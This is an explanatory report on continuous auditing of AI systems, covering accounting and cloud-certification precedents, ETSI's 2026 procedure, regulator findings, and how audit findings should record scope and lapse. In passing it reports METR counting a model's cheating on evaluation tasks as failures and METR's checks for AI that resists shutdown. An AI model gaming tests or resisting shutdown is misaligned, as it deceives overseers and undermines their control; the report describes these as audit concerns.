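A manager who knows that an auditor sees every decision the same day may act more honestly, or just more timidly. *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) addressed this question most directly, but it is unusable as evidence. It described an experiment with 72 experienced managers and reported that continuous monitoring made those with short-term incentives less likely to manipulate earnings, but also made managers less willing to continue with risky projects that were still viable.

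The journal retracted the paper in 2015. A university investigation had concluded in 2014 that Hunton fabricated data in two other papers. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more papers from its journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). It cited that pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to show that the original data existed, but found no evidence that they had known of the misconduct.

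*Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect* (2010), a follow-up with 61 managers, set out to explain why monitoring made managers cautious. Its journal has retracted it as well. Readers may still find the two abstracts and mistake one for a replication of the other. The retractions leave the question of whether monitoring affects managers about where it stood before 2008, and they don't show that it has no effect.

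The remaining evidence is weaker. *When employees have to make frequent reports, it lowers their performance* (Gies College of Business, 2020) summarises a study that reached this conclusion and was concerned with difficult projects whose outcomes are uncertain. The finding is consistent with the idea that close observation makes people cautious, but the employees had to report to a manager, whereas an auditor who reads transaction records gives them no extra work.

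*When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?* (Gonzalez, 2012) reports two experiments, run over several periods, in which participants faced either continuous or periodic audits and the chance of detection varied. Continuous audits reduced participants' perceived opportunity for fraud more than periodic audits did when the chance of detection was high, but less when it was low. One plausible reason is that people who are checked constantly and never caught soon learn how weak the checks are.

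However, Gonzalez also measured how often participants committed fraud when they stood to gain from it, and found no matching differences in behavior. Gonzalez suggests that the experiment's neutral wording, which avoided terms like "fraud", made cheating easy to excuse. That may be right, but Gonzalez offered this explanation after seeing the results. The conclusion that continuous auditing may sometimes increase the risk of fraud is therefore supported only by participants' perceptions.

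In *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees' Likelihood of Complying*, Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla asked 125 sales professionals how they would act under continuous or traditional auditing, in a crisis or in normal business. Conscientiousness affected stated compliance more in the crisis, but its effect did not depend on the type of audit. Answers about an imagined situation are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

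Deterrence is a hoped-for but unproven benefit of continuous auditing. The better reason to audit continuously is to find problems sooner.

### Auditors who check what they helped build

Internal audit departments often both give assurance that controls work and advise managers on how to improve them. Continuous auditing brings these two jobs closer together, because the auditors who know what to test also help design the system that tests it. If a control later fails, those auditors may be reviewing their own advice.

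In *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*, Barr-Pulliam (2019) ran an experiment with internal auditors that varied whether auditing was continuous and whether the department kept its assurance work separate from its consulting. The auditors then judged how likely managers were to manipulate earnings and how likely they themselves were to report it.

Either continuous auditing or separate roles made auditors more likely to report what they had found when managers had manipulated real business decisions, for instance by postponing maintenance to reach a profit target. Neither had a significant effect on reporting when managers had manipulated accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay.

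In *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, later researchers replicated the part of the original study about how likely manipulation seemed. They varied whether the company used its audit department as a training ground for future managers, another threat to objectivity, and their results were consistent with the original. According to a Wisconsin School of Business summary of Barr-Pulliam's work, continuous auditing can make internal audits more effective and may also raise concerns about the auditors' objectivity.

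These experiments measured auditors' judgements and did not count manipulations in real companies. Still, having different people design and test a control takes little effort compared with the doubt it removes. External auditors can also have this problem. If the retailer's external auditor proposes the cut-off score for the hiring tool and later tests the shortlist, the auditor has an interest in the result.

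### Certificates for cloud services

Cloud computing is a closer precedent for AI than accounting, because the auditor comes from outside and the system keeps changing. A company that rents storage or computing power can't inspect the provider's data centres, so it relies on a certificate from an independent body. *Trust is Good, Control is Better* (Lins, Schneider and Sunyaev, 2018) argues that because these certificates can be valid for several years, their reliability is in doubt when the services and their surroundings keep changing. It proposes that certifiers continuously audit selected criteria.

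Suppose one criterion is that the provider encrypts all stored data. The certifier's software could check the settings of every storage system each hour. If an engineer opened a new data centre in May and forgot to switch encryption on, the certifier would know within an hour. Under a yearly audit, customers might rely on a false certificate until the following spring. If another criterion were that staff handle security incidents competently, the certifier would still need to visit and talk to people.

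Certifiers also have to update the certificate based on what the software finds. *The Effect of Continuous Cloud Service Certification on Cloud Service Customers* (Lins, 2017) describes certifiers who assess each change or event and adjust their reports at once. Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar "live certification" for AI companies years later.

Who runs the checks matters a good deal, because a provider that only sends customers its own hourly readings is monitoring itself. In the European project EU-SEC, continuous certification combines an ordinary point-in-time certification with continuous assessment, and an independent auditing body controls both. A white paper from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, ranks this as the strongest form of assurance in the scheme. According to the paper, banks and health companies are especially likely to want it, because they hold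 sensitive data and could not get up-to-date confirmation that their providers were protecting it.

The published evidence suggests that customer demand has not yet been enough to bring continuous certification into wide use. In 2017 Lins wrote that researchers had evaluated it only in trials. In *Drivers vs. Inhibitors*, Teigeler, Lins and Sunyaev likewise found that adoption was at an early stage, and they examined why providers take part or stay out. A later European project, MEDINA, included the views of security auditors, and *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification of Cloud Services in MEDINA* still discussed how to develop the practice and introduce it to the market.

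Cloud providers may hesitate to adopt continuous certification because they would have to give the certifier a constant supply of internal data and could lose their certificate at any time, while a competitor with an ordinary certificate keeps it until the next audit. The design for auditing a changing cloud service from outside is well developed, but there is little evidence yet that it makes services more secure, or that providers will accept it unless a customer or regulator insists.

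### What carries over to AI

Many of these methods would work for an AI system with few changes. The retailer could record every CV, its score, the cut-off in force and the name of the model that produced the score. Software could check those records against rules and send the exceptions to an auditor. Vasarhelyi's lowest level of alarm, for faults in the audit software, would be just as useful here, since a broken test can report no exceptions even when there are problems.

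The rules that auditing software checks are harder to write for AI systems because many of their properties have no agreed measure. Accountants agree on what a ledger entry is and how entries must add up, so they will find the same $0.3 million missing from the billing equation whichever way they count. In Facchini's audits, whether the elite premium rose or fell between two models could depend on the unit, and no accounting standard specifies which figure the software should monitor.

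Even when everyone accepts the measure, chance can cause false alarms. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to the retailer each day, all equally qualified, and the tool treats them alike, shortlisting half of each group on average. The women's rate would still fall more than five percentage points below the men's on about three days in ten. An auditor who checked the five-point limit every day would therefore get a false alarm more than once a week. Pooling results over 20 working days would reduce false alarms to about one check in 80, but a real change could then go unnoticed for weeks. Checks for duplicate invoices avoid this trade-off because a single duplicate is enough to prove an error.

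Software can check some facts about an AI system the way it checks ledger entries. After every application, it can check whether the retailer called the same model identifier as in the March audit and whether a recruiter reviewed any rejection before the email went out. These checks require no statistics and leave little room for argument. They don't establish that the tool is fair, but a change in one of these facts is a good reason to test its fairness again.

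## Adapting continuous auditing to AI systems

In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied continuous auditing, an idea from accounting, to AI. They found no established research combining the two. They defined continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that helps auditors by automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They expected to have to adapt the accounting designs, which track invoices and purchase orders through a company. They also examined what was already available to AI auditors.

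One paper gave each existing tool or framework one point for each of six properties: it works in near real time, repeats regularly, collects data, runs automatically, uses criteria fixed in advance, and serves a legal requirement. Eight of the 38 tools and frameworks in the paper's table scored five or six, although its text gives the count as seven out of 35. Only eight of the 38 repeat regularly, and two of the top scorers are not among them.

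These scores are generous, so the shortage Minkkinen and colleagues found was probably worse than the totals suggest. They acknowledge that ordinary audits also collect data, use fixed criteria and serve legal requirements. Yet Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, reached "medium suitability" on those three points alone. The researchers also scored the tools by reading documents, without running them.

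*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) is a three-part blueprint for the infrastructure that continuous AI auditing lacked. The knowledge part collects audit questions, documentation standards and metrics. The process part describes how an auditor scopes an audit, sets it up, collects records and reports the results. The architecture part describes the software for each step.

The requirements came from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to track the model's average confidence for each type of detail. In the other, small health companies pooled their users' data on a shared platform, and an auditor could ask whether the software had checked consent before collecting data for a study. An auditor can use the log to answer the consent question with a yes or no. Average confidence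 is harder to interpret because it can stay high while the model's answers get worse.

In both projects, the team needed several rounds of workshops to decide what to record, much as the AT&T developers had needed to interview auditors. The team built part of the design as a prototype called AuditBox and left a comprehensive evaluation for later.

### ETSI's procedure, step by step

In January 2026, ETSI, one of three official European standards organisations, published a full procedure for continuously auditing AI systems. The EU's AI Act does not require it, but ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) offers it as one way to meet the Act's requirements and predicts that later standards will probably demand continuous assessment. Fraunhofer FOKUS, whose white paper covered EU-SEC's cloud certificates, reports in *Continuous auditing of AI systems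 in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in the consortium that worked on the specification.

One of ETSI's examples is a fictional company, ACME Retail Analytics, that forecasts next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. If shoppers change their habits, the forecasts become inaccurate and the shop buys too much or too little stock.

The company starts with scoping, gathering every requirement that applies to the system, from laws to its own policies, into one document. Where requirements conflict, binding law prevails over harmonised standards (the technical standards that support EU laws), which prevail over industry practice and internal policy. Based on the AI Act's articles on risk management and on accuracy, ACME aims to watch continuously for changes in the data that would harm its predictions.

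Next the company makes the aim measurable, which ETSI calls operationalisation. It names the qualities at stake and the risks to them, then writes a requirement, a metric and a method of measurement. ACME's requirement is that the company should detect and address significant drift in the data, with a check every day and at every new release. Its metric is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the data used for training with the data coming in now. The software sorts the data into bands and adds up, over all bands,

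PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

where p is a band's share of the training data and q its share today. Identical data give zero. Suppose that 50% of products sold slowly in the training data, 30% moderately and 20% fast, and that the shares are now 29%, 30% and 41%. The slow band contributes 0.114, the middle band nothing and the fast band 0.151, so the index is about 0.27.

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates major drift. ACME sets its limit at 0.20. ETSI requires companies to justify a threshold by the system's intended use, but its example includes no reason for choosing 0.20 over 0.15 or 0.25.

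All these choices go into one specification, which software can load directly as its settings. Stakeholders review and approve it before the first round of auditing. In each round, the software gathers evidence such as logs and data samples, compares the measurements with the thresholds and reports a status. The company corrects what failed, and the next round of measurements tests the correction. A round can start on a schedule, after an update or when something looks wrong.

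In ETSI's example, the index is 0.27 on 7 August, and ACME's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it prepares the inputs. If ACME held what ETSI calls a "living certificate", the certifier's software would read the same result and could update or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI lets each certification scheme decide how serious a failure must be for revocation.

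According to the August report, the index had exceeded the limit for three consecutive days. ACME's specification sets a daily check and a limit of 0.20 but has no three-day rule, so the status after the first day over the limit is unclear. An auditor should insist that the specification state from the start how many days over the limit trigger an alarm, because a company that can decide this afterwards can put off any alarm.

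### What a "conformant" status can hide

ETSI's other example is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. The assistant's answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scanner detects it in 0.3%, and the report calls the system "conformant".

In 10,000 entries, that would mean 30 detections, although the requirement permits none. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the engineering team considered a rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk. This may be sensible, but the company's own engineers made that decision, and a customer who saw only the requirement and the status would believe that nothing had leaked. Anyone who publishes such a status should print the threshold and the measured value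 next to it.

The drift index has a different gap, because it covers only input data. An index like ACME's would have missed the June switch of the model behind the retailer's hiring tool, since the applicants' CVs did not change. ETSI requires a new assessment whenever someone deploys a new model, but the retailer had not deployed one. To detect the switch, the retailer would have needed a metric for outcomes, such as shortlisting rates.

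ETSI also lets a deployer's software query a supplier's own assessment results and include them in the deployer's assessment. This could have warned the retailer if the provider had offered such a service and reported the switch.

### Three routes to a status

ETSI describes three routes by which the evidence can lead to a formal result.

| Route | Who sets the metrics and runs the checks | Who decides whether the system conforms | Result |
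|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company | A recorded status |
| Third-party assessment | The company | An independent outside body | Typically an opinion or report |
| Certification | The company | An accredited certification body | A certificate, or its revocation |

The second column is the same in every row. Even a certifier works from evidence the company produced, using metrics the company defined. Lam and colleagues also accepted tests run by the company, but a certifier that reads a live feed faces the additional risk that the company could change what goes into the feed on any day between reviews.

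For living certificates, ETSI makes the company liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certifier liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. This division of liability does not mention metrics that measure the wrong thing, so the contract should specify who is liable for them.

Minkkinen and colleagues expected continuous auditing of AI to suit internal auditors best, because it needs constant access to the system. ETSI's routes allow outside auditors to do it, but only if the company supplies them with evidence.

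### What an Australian regulator found

In an April letter to the firms it supervises, Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds reported that a selected group of large firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods in late 2025 (APRA, 2026). APRA considers these methods ill suited to models that adapt and degrade. Few of the firms had continuous validation or monitoring that would reveal drift, bias or failed controls in good time.

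The letter also suggests why. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, and APRA saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights or model updates. A bank that uses a vendor's model may therefore be unable to monitor it properly.

This evidence is useful because the firms were large and closely supervised. If they seldom monitored their AI continuously, smaller firms are unlikely to be far ahead. But APRA does not say how many firms it examined, how many it meant by "few", or how it judged them. It also chose which firms to examine, so nobody can calculate an industry-wide rate from the letter.

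APRA also did not compare outcomes. It looked at how firms check their own systems, and the letter does not report whether the few that monitored continuously had fewer failures or caught them sooner. APRA expects monitoring to be continuous and proportionate to how critical the use is, but that expectation is a supervisor's judgement. APRA has continued to press the point. In August, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reported that it planned to require reviews of AI governance. *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026) reported that APRA's John Lonsdale said in November that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated.

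### Who audits the monitor?

Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, agrees with APRA's criticism but rejects the idea that continuous monitoring can replace audits. Brown (2026) argues in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* that monitoring software may itself be wrong, so its results are worth little until someone independent has evaluated the software on a particular day. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem.

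BABL AI sells independent audits, so it would profit if companies accepted the argument. However, Minkkinen and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, raised the same worry four years earlier. They wrote that if an automated system audits an AI system, somebody has to audit the automated system, and so on without end.

Suppose the retailer's dashboard compares shortlisting rates for men and women but leaves out everyone whose first name it can't classify by gender. If the tool rejects most of the women with unfamiliar names, the dashboard may show no gap. Running it every hour instead of every month wouldn't fix this, because each run would leave out the same group.

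Brown also cites three clauses of the ETSI specification as support, but claims more than the text supports. Clause 5.1 does require a point-in-time review, as Brown says, because stakeholders must approve the specification once at the start and again after "significant changes". But ETSI defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest or concern in the system, so the clause doesn't require approval from an independent professional.

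Clause 5.2 lists what an organisation needs beforehand, such as technical expertise and named people who own the risks. Brown infers that someone qualified must verify this on a particular day, but the clause requires the organisation itself to ensure it. Clause 6.3.3 comes closest to what Brown wants. Brown quotes it as saying that the outside auditor "shall verify or formally accept" the company's scope and metrics, but omits the words "where applicable". Formal acceptance could also mean little more than a signature.

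ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement but lets companies on the self-assessment route audit themselves. The specification therefore puts a dated review first but does not always require that review to be independent. An external auditor should treat this as a weakness in the specification and should not assume that an independent review has already taken place, though Brown's reading might suggest it has.

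The argument itself is stronger, though the amount of checking depends on the monitor. An auditor can test a program that counts shortlisted applicants by recalculating last month's figures from the original records. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend simple, transparent audit software for this reason. A language model that grades another model's answers is much harder to check, because the auditor has to compare its grades with people's judgements. Its provider may also change it later. Brown says the monitor is more stable than the system it checks, which is likely for the counting program but doubtful for the grading model.

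Some of this checking can be continuous. Each week the auditor could feed the dashboard invented results in which women do ten points worse than men, and see whether the alarm goes off. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly lists scheduled challenge as a separate activity from monitoring. But invented results can't show whether a five-point gap in shortlisting is the right thing to measure, or whether the dashboard includes everyone it should. Someone has to judge that before the loop starts, so automation can't answer this part of Brown's objection.

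*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that both of the EU AI Act's routes to conformity also presuppose a point-in-time assessment of a system whose behaviour stays within the assessed limits. A provider can avoid a new assessment for changes that it specified and documented in the first one. The European Commission has not yet addressed whether gradual drift within known bounds counts as a foreseen change.

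### Frameworks are not yet evidence

ETSI (2026) said when announcing its specification that providers and auditors could use it to detect failures in real time, so that AI systems remain trustworthy after deployment. In the specification's two examples, however, checks run weekly or daily. Both examples concern invented companies, so they show how the parts of the procedure fit together but provide no evidence that it prevents harm.

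Other recent frameworks have the same limit. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for assessing how organisations manage AI in robots and other physical systems, tried its procedure on documents from a fictional robot maker. It states that the results do not estimate what an auditor would find in real organisations. *R-BED* calls the benefit of its monitoring scheme a hypothesis and says that its schedules and thresholds are not based on data.

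The AuditMAI projects come closest to a field trial because they involved a real agency and real companies. They suggest that software can gather scattered records and let auditors query them. Waltersdorfer and colleagues did not report whether anyone found faults sooner as a result, and they warn that their choice of projects and their role as observers may have biased their findings.

Simple arithmetic still suggests a benefit. If 50 women apply to the retailer each working day and the June switch lowers their chance of being shortlisted by ten percentage points, five fewer women are shortlisted each day. If nobody notices until the next yearly audit in March, nearly 1,000 women lose a place on the shortlist. A monitor that pools 20 working days of results would very probably catch a change this large in its first full period, after about 100 women have lost a place.

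This calculation assumes that somebody reads the alarm and that the retailer then stops using the tool. A trial could test both assumptions. A company that hires at many sites could turn on monitoring one site at a time, in random order, and an outside researcher could count the days from each fault to its correction. The researcher would need another way to find faults at sites without monitoring, because undetected faults would make those sites look better than they are.

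## Writing findings that state what they cover and when they lapse

A monitor can show that a system has changed, but readers can't tell how the change affects an old audit unless the auditor wrote down what the conclusion depended on. Suppose the notice on the retailer's website reads: "An independent audit found that our hiring tool treats men and women fairly." Readers can't tell which version of the tool the auditor tested, when, or against what rule, so no later event could show them that the notice has stopped being true.

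### What to record

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. For a system that changes, the auditor should also record each fact that could invalidate the conclusion if it changed.

| Record | In the retailer's audit | What could change |
|---|---|---|
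| Model identifier and served version | The name the retailer requested, and the version that answered, if the provider disclosed it | The provider redirects the name |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) and safeguards | The retailer's instructions, filters and cut-off score | The retailer edits them |
| Access route | The retailer's live application form | Another route may have different filters or another version |
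| Test dates | The first and last day of testing | Months may pass before publication |
| Test version | The CV pairs, the software and the scoring rules | A later auditor uses a different test |
| Criteria version | The city's rule as it stood in March | The city amends the rule |
| Uncertainty | A range around each measured gap | A later difference may be noise |

The served version can be hard to establish even when the company cooperates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR received one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR obtained its results after the warning, except where it clearly refers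 to an early checkpoint. If METR had dated its results only by month, readers could not have known which version it tested.

The record should include the scoring rules, because changing them can change a result as much as a new model can. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR counted 14 attempts as failures because the model cheated. If it had counted successful cheating as success and left out seven faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR's conclusion would have been the same, but a later auditor who switched scoring rules without noticing could report that the model's time horizon had nearly doubled.

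The retailer's audit shows why the auditor should also keep the individual results. Suppose that, of the 2,000 pairs of CVs in the March test, the tool shortlisted only the man in 120, only the woman in 80, and treated both alike in the rest. The gap is then 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, comfortably within the five-point limit. If the auditor had kept only the two shortlisting rates, 50% and 48%, a later reader would have to treat the men and women as separate samples. The interval would then run from about −1.1 to 5.1, and the pass would no longer be secure. (Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, which would be too optimistic if the auditor reused a few names many times.)

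### One version, a family or a process

An auditor can make a finding last longer by making a wider claim, but a wider claim needs different evidence. A finding about the retailer's tool with one version of the model needs only the March test, and it lapses when the version changes. A finding about a family of models needs tests of several versions, which is the cross-version remedy in Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring. Those tests give better grounds for suspecting the next model than for approving it.

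A finding about a process could stay valid through many model changes. Suppose the auditor finds that the retailer retested its tool within ten working days of every model change in the past year. That finding can still hold after the next change because it concerns how the retailer handles changes. But the auditor needs evidence from several changes. If there were only three, a retailer that met the deadline half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of a perfect record.

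*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) works out how such findings could apply to a whole company. A safety framework is a developer's own written rules for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether the company follows those rules. Whether the rules are good enough is a separate question, which the paper calls adequacy.

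In one method that Homewood and colleagues consider, the company or a firm it hires turns each commitment into an objective and a set of controls before the review begins. In one of their invented examples, the objective is to keep a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough, accurate after deployment. The controls include a quarterly threat-model review and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and records any deviations.

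A company could hold every one of those meetings and still misjudge the risk, so a reader who takes "compliant" to mean "safe" is assuming adequacy without evidence. The finding should also name the kind of evidence behind it. Organisation charts and board minutes can show that a company has assigned responsibility for a control, but the reviewer needs logs, interviews or walkthroughs to learn whether staff carry out the control.

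Process findings can lapse too, because companies rewrite their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic commits to commissioning a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, so a review of the year to the end of July 2026 would have had to apply those five versions and the one in force when the year began.

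Some of the changes were minor, but one clarified what a threshold meant. Anthropic explained in April that its February wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. It had meant capabilities. In March, a finding that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold could therefore have meant two different things.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Under that policy the same evaluations would have been on time, so the finding "Anthropic evaluates its models on schedule" is incomplete without the policy's version number.

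Findings should also name the framework they cover, because a company may have more than one. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers offensive hacking and harmful manipulation, which are not among the Responsible Scaling Policy's current thresholds. Even when a finding names the right framework, the rule it checks may be vague, and confirming that a company followed a vague rule doesn't make the rule precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Reviewers should therefore quote the rule they applied and explain how they interpreted it.

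### Conditions that somebody can check

Brundage and colleagues propose live certification that depends on validity conditions, the stated facts that must remain true for a conclusion to hold. The certifier would keep a current record of these conditions, and companies would warn auditors of upcoming changes. Brundage and colleagues also suggest an alternative in which certificates expire after a fixed time. They cite parallels in information security, where certified organisations must keep their controls working as circumstances change, and in aviation, where a company that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amended approval.

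A condition is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell when it stops holding. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. One was that OpenAI did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR was right to list these assumptions openly, but if OpenAI had relaxed the oversight a month later, readers could not have known that the conclusion relied on an assumption that was no longer true. For each condition, the finding should name who will monitor it, what they will check and how soon they must report a change.

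Anthropic's policy partly addresses changes made after a report is published. When its Risk Reports describe a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. But it generally reports those changes in the next Risk Report, and these appear every three to six months, so a reader could rely on a weakened safeguard for most of that time.

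Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic decides which models qualify, and the policy sets no numerical threshold. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this problem of materiality. They explain that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products, and that changes in behaviour can be subtle or gradual.

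Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and they express this threshold as a sum of money. Where an AI audit has a numerical criterion, the auditor can use it to judge whether a change to the system is material. The retailer's contract could list changes that always require a retest, such as a new model identifier or an edit to the instructions. The auditor would use the retest to decide whether the change was material. If the top of the new interval stays below five points, the approval continues, and otherwise it lapses. The retailer's website should mark the approval as under review until the retest is complete.

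The retailer should always compare each update with the March result. If it compared each update only with the one before, five updates that each added 0.8 points to the gap could all look harmless, although together they would widen the gap from 2 points to 6.

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but retesting after every listed change need not be excessive. Chauvin and colleagues suspected fewer than one unannounced change per endpoint per year. It is harder to say when a finding lapses if it has no numerical limit. For example, nobody has agreed how much better at biology a model must become before an old conclusion about weapons risk stops being reliable. Before they see the next model, auditors can at least state how large a change they would treat as material.

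### Rules for later events and planned changes

Accountants have long had rules for events that happen after the date their accounts describe. International Standard on Auditing 560 builds on a distinction between evidence of conditions that existed on that date and evidence of conditions that arose later. If a customer's bankruptcy in January shows that its debt was already doubtful in December, the company corrects the December figures. If a warehouse burns down in January, the company leaves the December figures unchanged and discloses the fire if it is important enough.

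AI auditors could use the same distinction. If the retailer's auditor finds in July that the test software had mixed up some of the names, the March result was wrong from the start and needs correcting. If instead the provider switched models in June, the March result was right, and the auditor should add a note that it describes an earlier model. METR made a correction of the first kind in March 2026, when it fixed an error in its statistical method that had affected its published time horizons, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

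The standard also requires financial auditors to look for relevant events up to the day they sign. An AI auditor should likewise check, just before signing, that the tested model is still in use. After signing, financial auditors no longer have to search, but they must act if they learn of a fact that would have changed the report. That rule works for accounts, which describe a past year, but is too weak for an approval that people rely on in the present, because an AI system can change at any time after the auditor signs.

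The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise foreseeable changes to an AI-enabled medical device in advance. The manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

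The retailer and its auditor could agree on a small plan of this kind that lets the retailer set the cut-off score anywhere between 60 and 70, as long as it reruns the CV test each time, sends the auditor the raw results and stays within the five-point limit. Replacing the model would fall outside the plan and require the auditor to return.

This approach suits changes that the audited company controls, such as a device maker's updates to its own software. The retailer can't plan for a model switch that the provider makes without warning, so the auditor would need the plan for the retailer's changes and the later-event rule for the provider's.

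### Conclusions about systems that do not exist yet

An auditor can also make a conclusion last longer by including a margin for expected change, as METR did twice in 2025. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further "incremental development" was unlikely to produce AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can survive and resist shutdown without human help. By "incremental" it meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5, with no important change in architecture or in what the model could access.

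METR later acknowledged that this condition was flawed, because someone had to measure a new model's capabilities to find out whether the old conclusion applied to it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead made its conclusion cover OpenAI's models over the next six months.

METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and how uncertain that rate was. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, which allowed more time for growth. It used the 97.5th percentile as its upper limit, which came to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other reasonable methods gave different answers, METR rounded the limit up to 20 hours, which it still judged too low for either danger. It excluded major algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

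The forecast seems to have held, but there is little evidence. METR added GPT-5.4 to its list on 10 April 2026. An AI-generated news item bylined Smith puts that model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure, well below METR's estimate. GPT-5.5 still had no published time horizon in METR's May update, and METR's forecast also covered models OpenAI had not released.

METR would also have struggled to show that the forecast was wrong. It now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have distinguished a model at 19 hours from one at 22. It had also added tasks and corrected its method since making the forecast. An auditor who sets a limit should make sure the test can detect a breach and keep the original version of the test to check for one.

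METR's forecast covered only OpenAI. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to reach the range above 16 hours, where METR's measurements are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. Anyone who had read the forecast as industry-wide would have had much less reason to be reassured.

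METR inferred that a time horizon below 20 hours meant the dangers were absent, because earlier models had done worse in real work than in tests. The inference may well have been right, but the measurements can't confirm it.

Forward-looking conclusions are still useful because readers have to make decisions between audits. But these conclusions need a clear end date, and someone has to watch for the events they exclude. METR hoped to set up systems that would catch breaks in the trend early. Without such systems, a reader in February 2026 could not have known whether the forecast still applied.

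### Approvals lapse, adverse findings stay open

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding lapse automatically once its assumptions fail. A company could then get rid of a damaging finding by waiting for the next update. It would be better to apply their rule only to approvals and keep an adverse finding open until someone retests the system.

A good objection to this is that a new model weakens old evidence equally whether the result was good or bad. If the retailer's tool failed in March with a model the provider has since retired, the failure doesn't prove the tool fails now. Facchini's results are mixed, since the preference for elite graduates survived every change of model, but GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared within a year.

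The objection rules out writing "the tool discriminates" in the present tense for years, but it doesn't show that the problem has been solved. An open finding should mean that the auditor found a problem on a stated date and no independent party has since shown that it is gone. A lapsed approval should mean that current evidence is missing, and readers should not treat it as a failure.

In fairness, the company should have a way to close the finding. The original auditor may have run out of money or moved on to other work, so any qualified independent auditor should be able to do the retest, using new CVs. The retest should also check whether the bias has moved elsewhere, as it did in DeepSeek's models.

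The retailer should not be able to keep retesting until the tool passes by chance. Suppose the tool's true gap is 6 points, and a retest of 2,000 pairs closes the finding whenever the measured gap is 5 or less. The tool would pass about one time in 13, and a retailer that tried five times would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one pass. If the whole 95% interval had to be below 5 points, the chance over five tries would fall to less than 1 in 500. However, under this stricter rule, a tool with an acceptable true gap of 4 points would fail about seven retests in ten. The retailer could reduce that risk by paying for a larger test.

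A more serious drawback is that companies may refuse audits, especially voluntary ones, if a bad result is hard to remove. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the four participating companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that feared a lasting bad result might never have joined. The rule is therefore easiest to apply where a regulator or customer requires the audit. In a voluntary audit, companies might accept the rule if they had an agreed right to a prompt retest.

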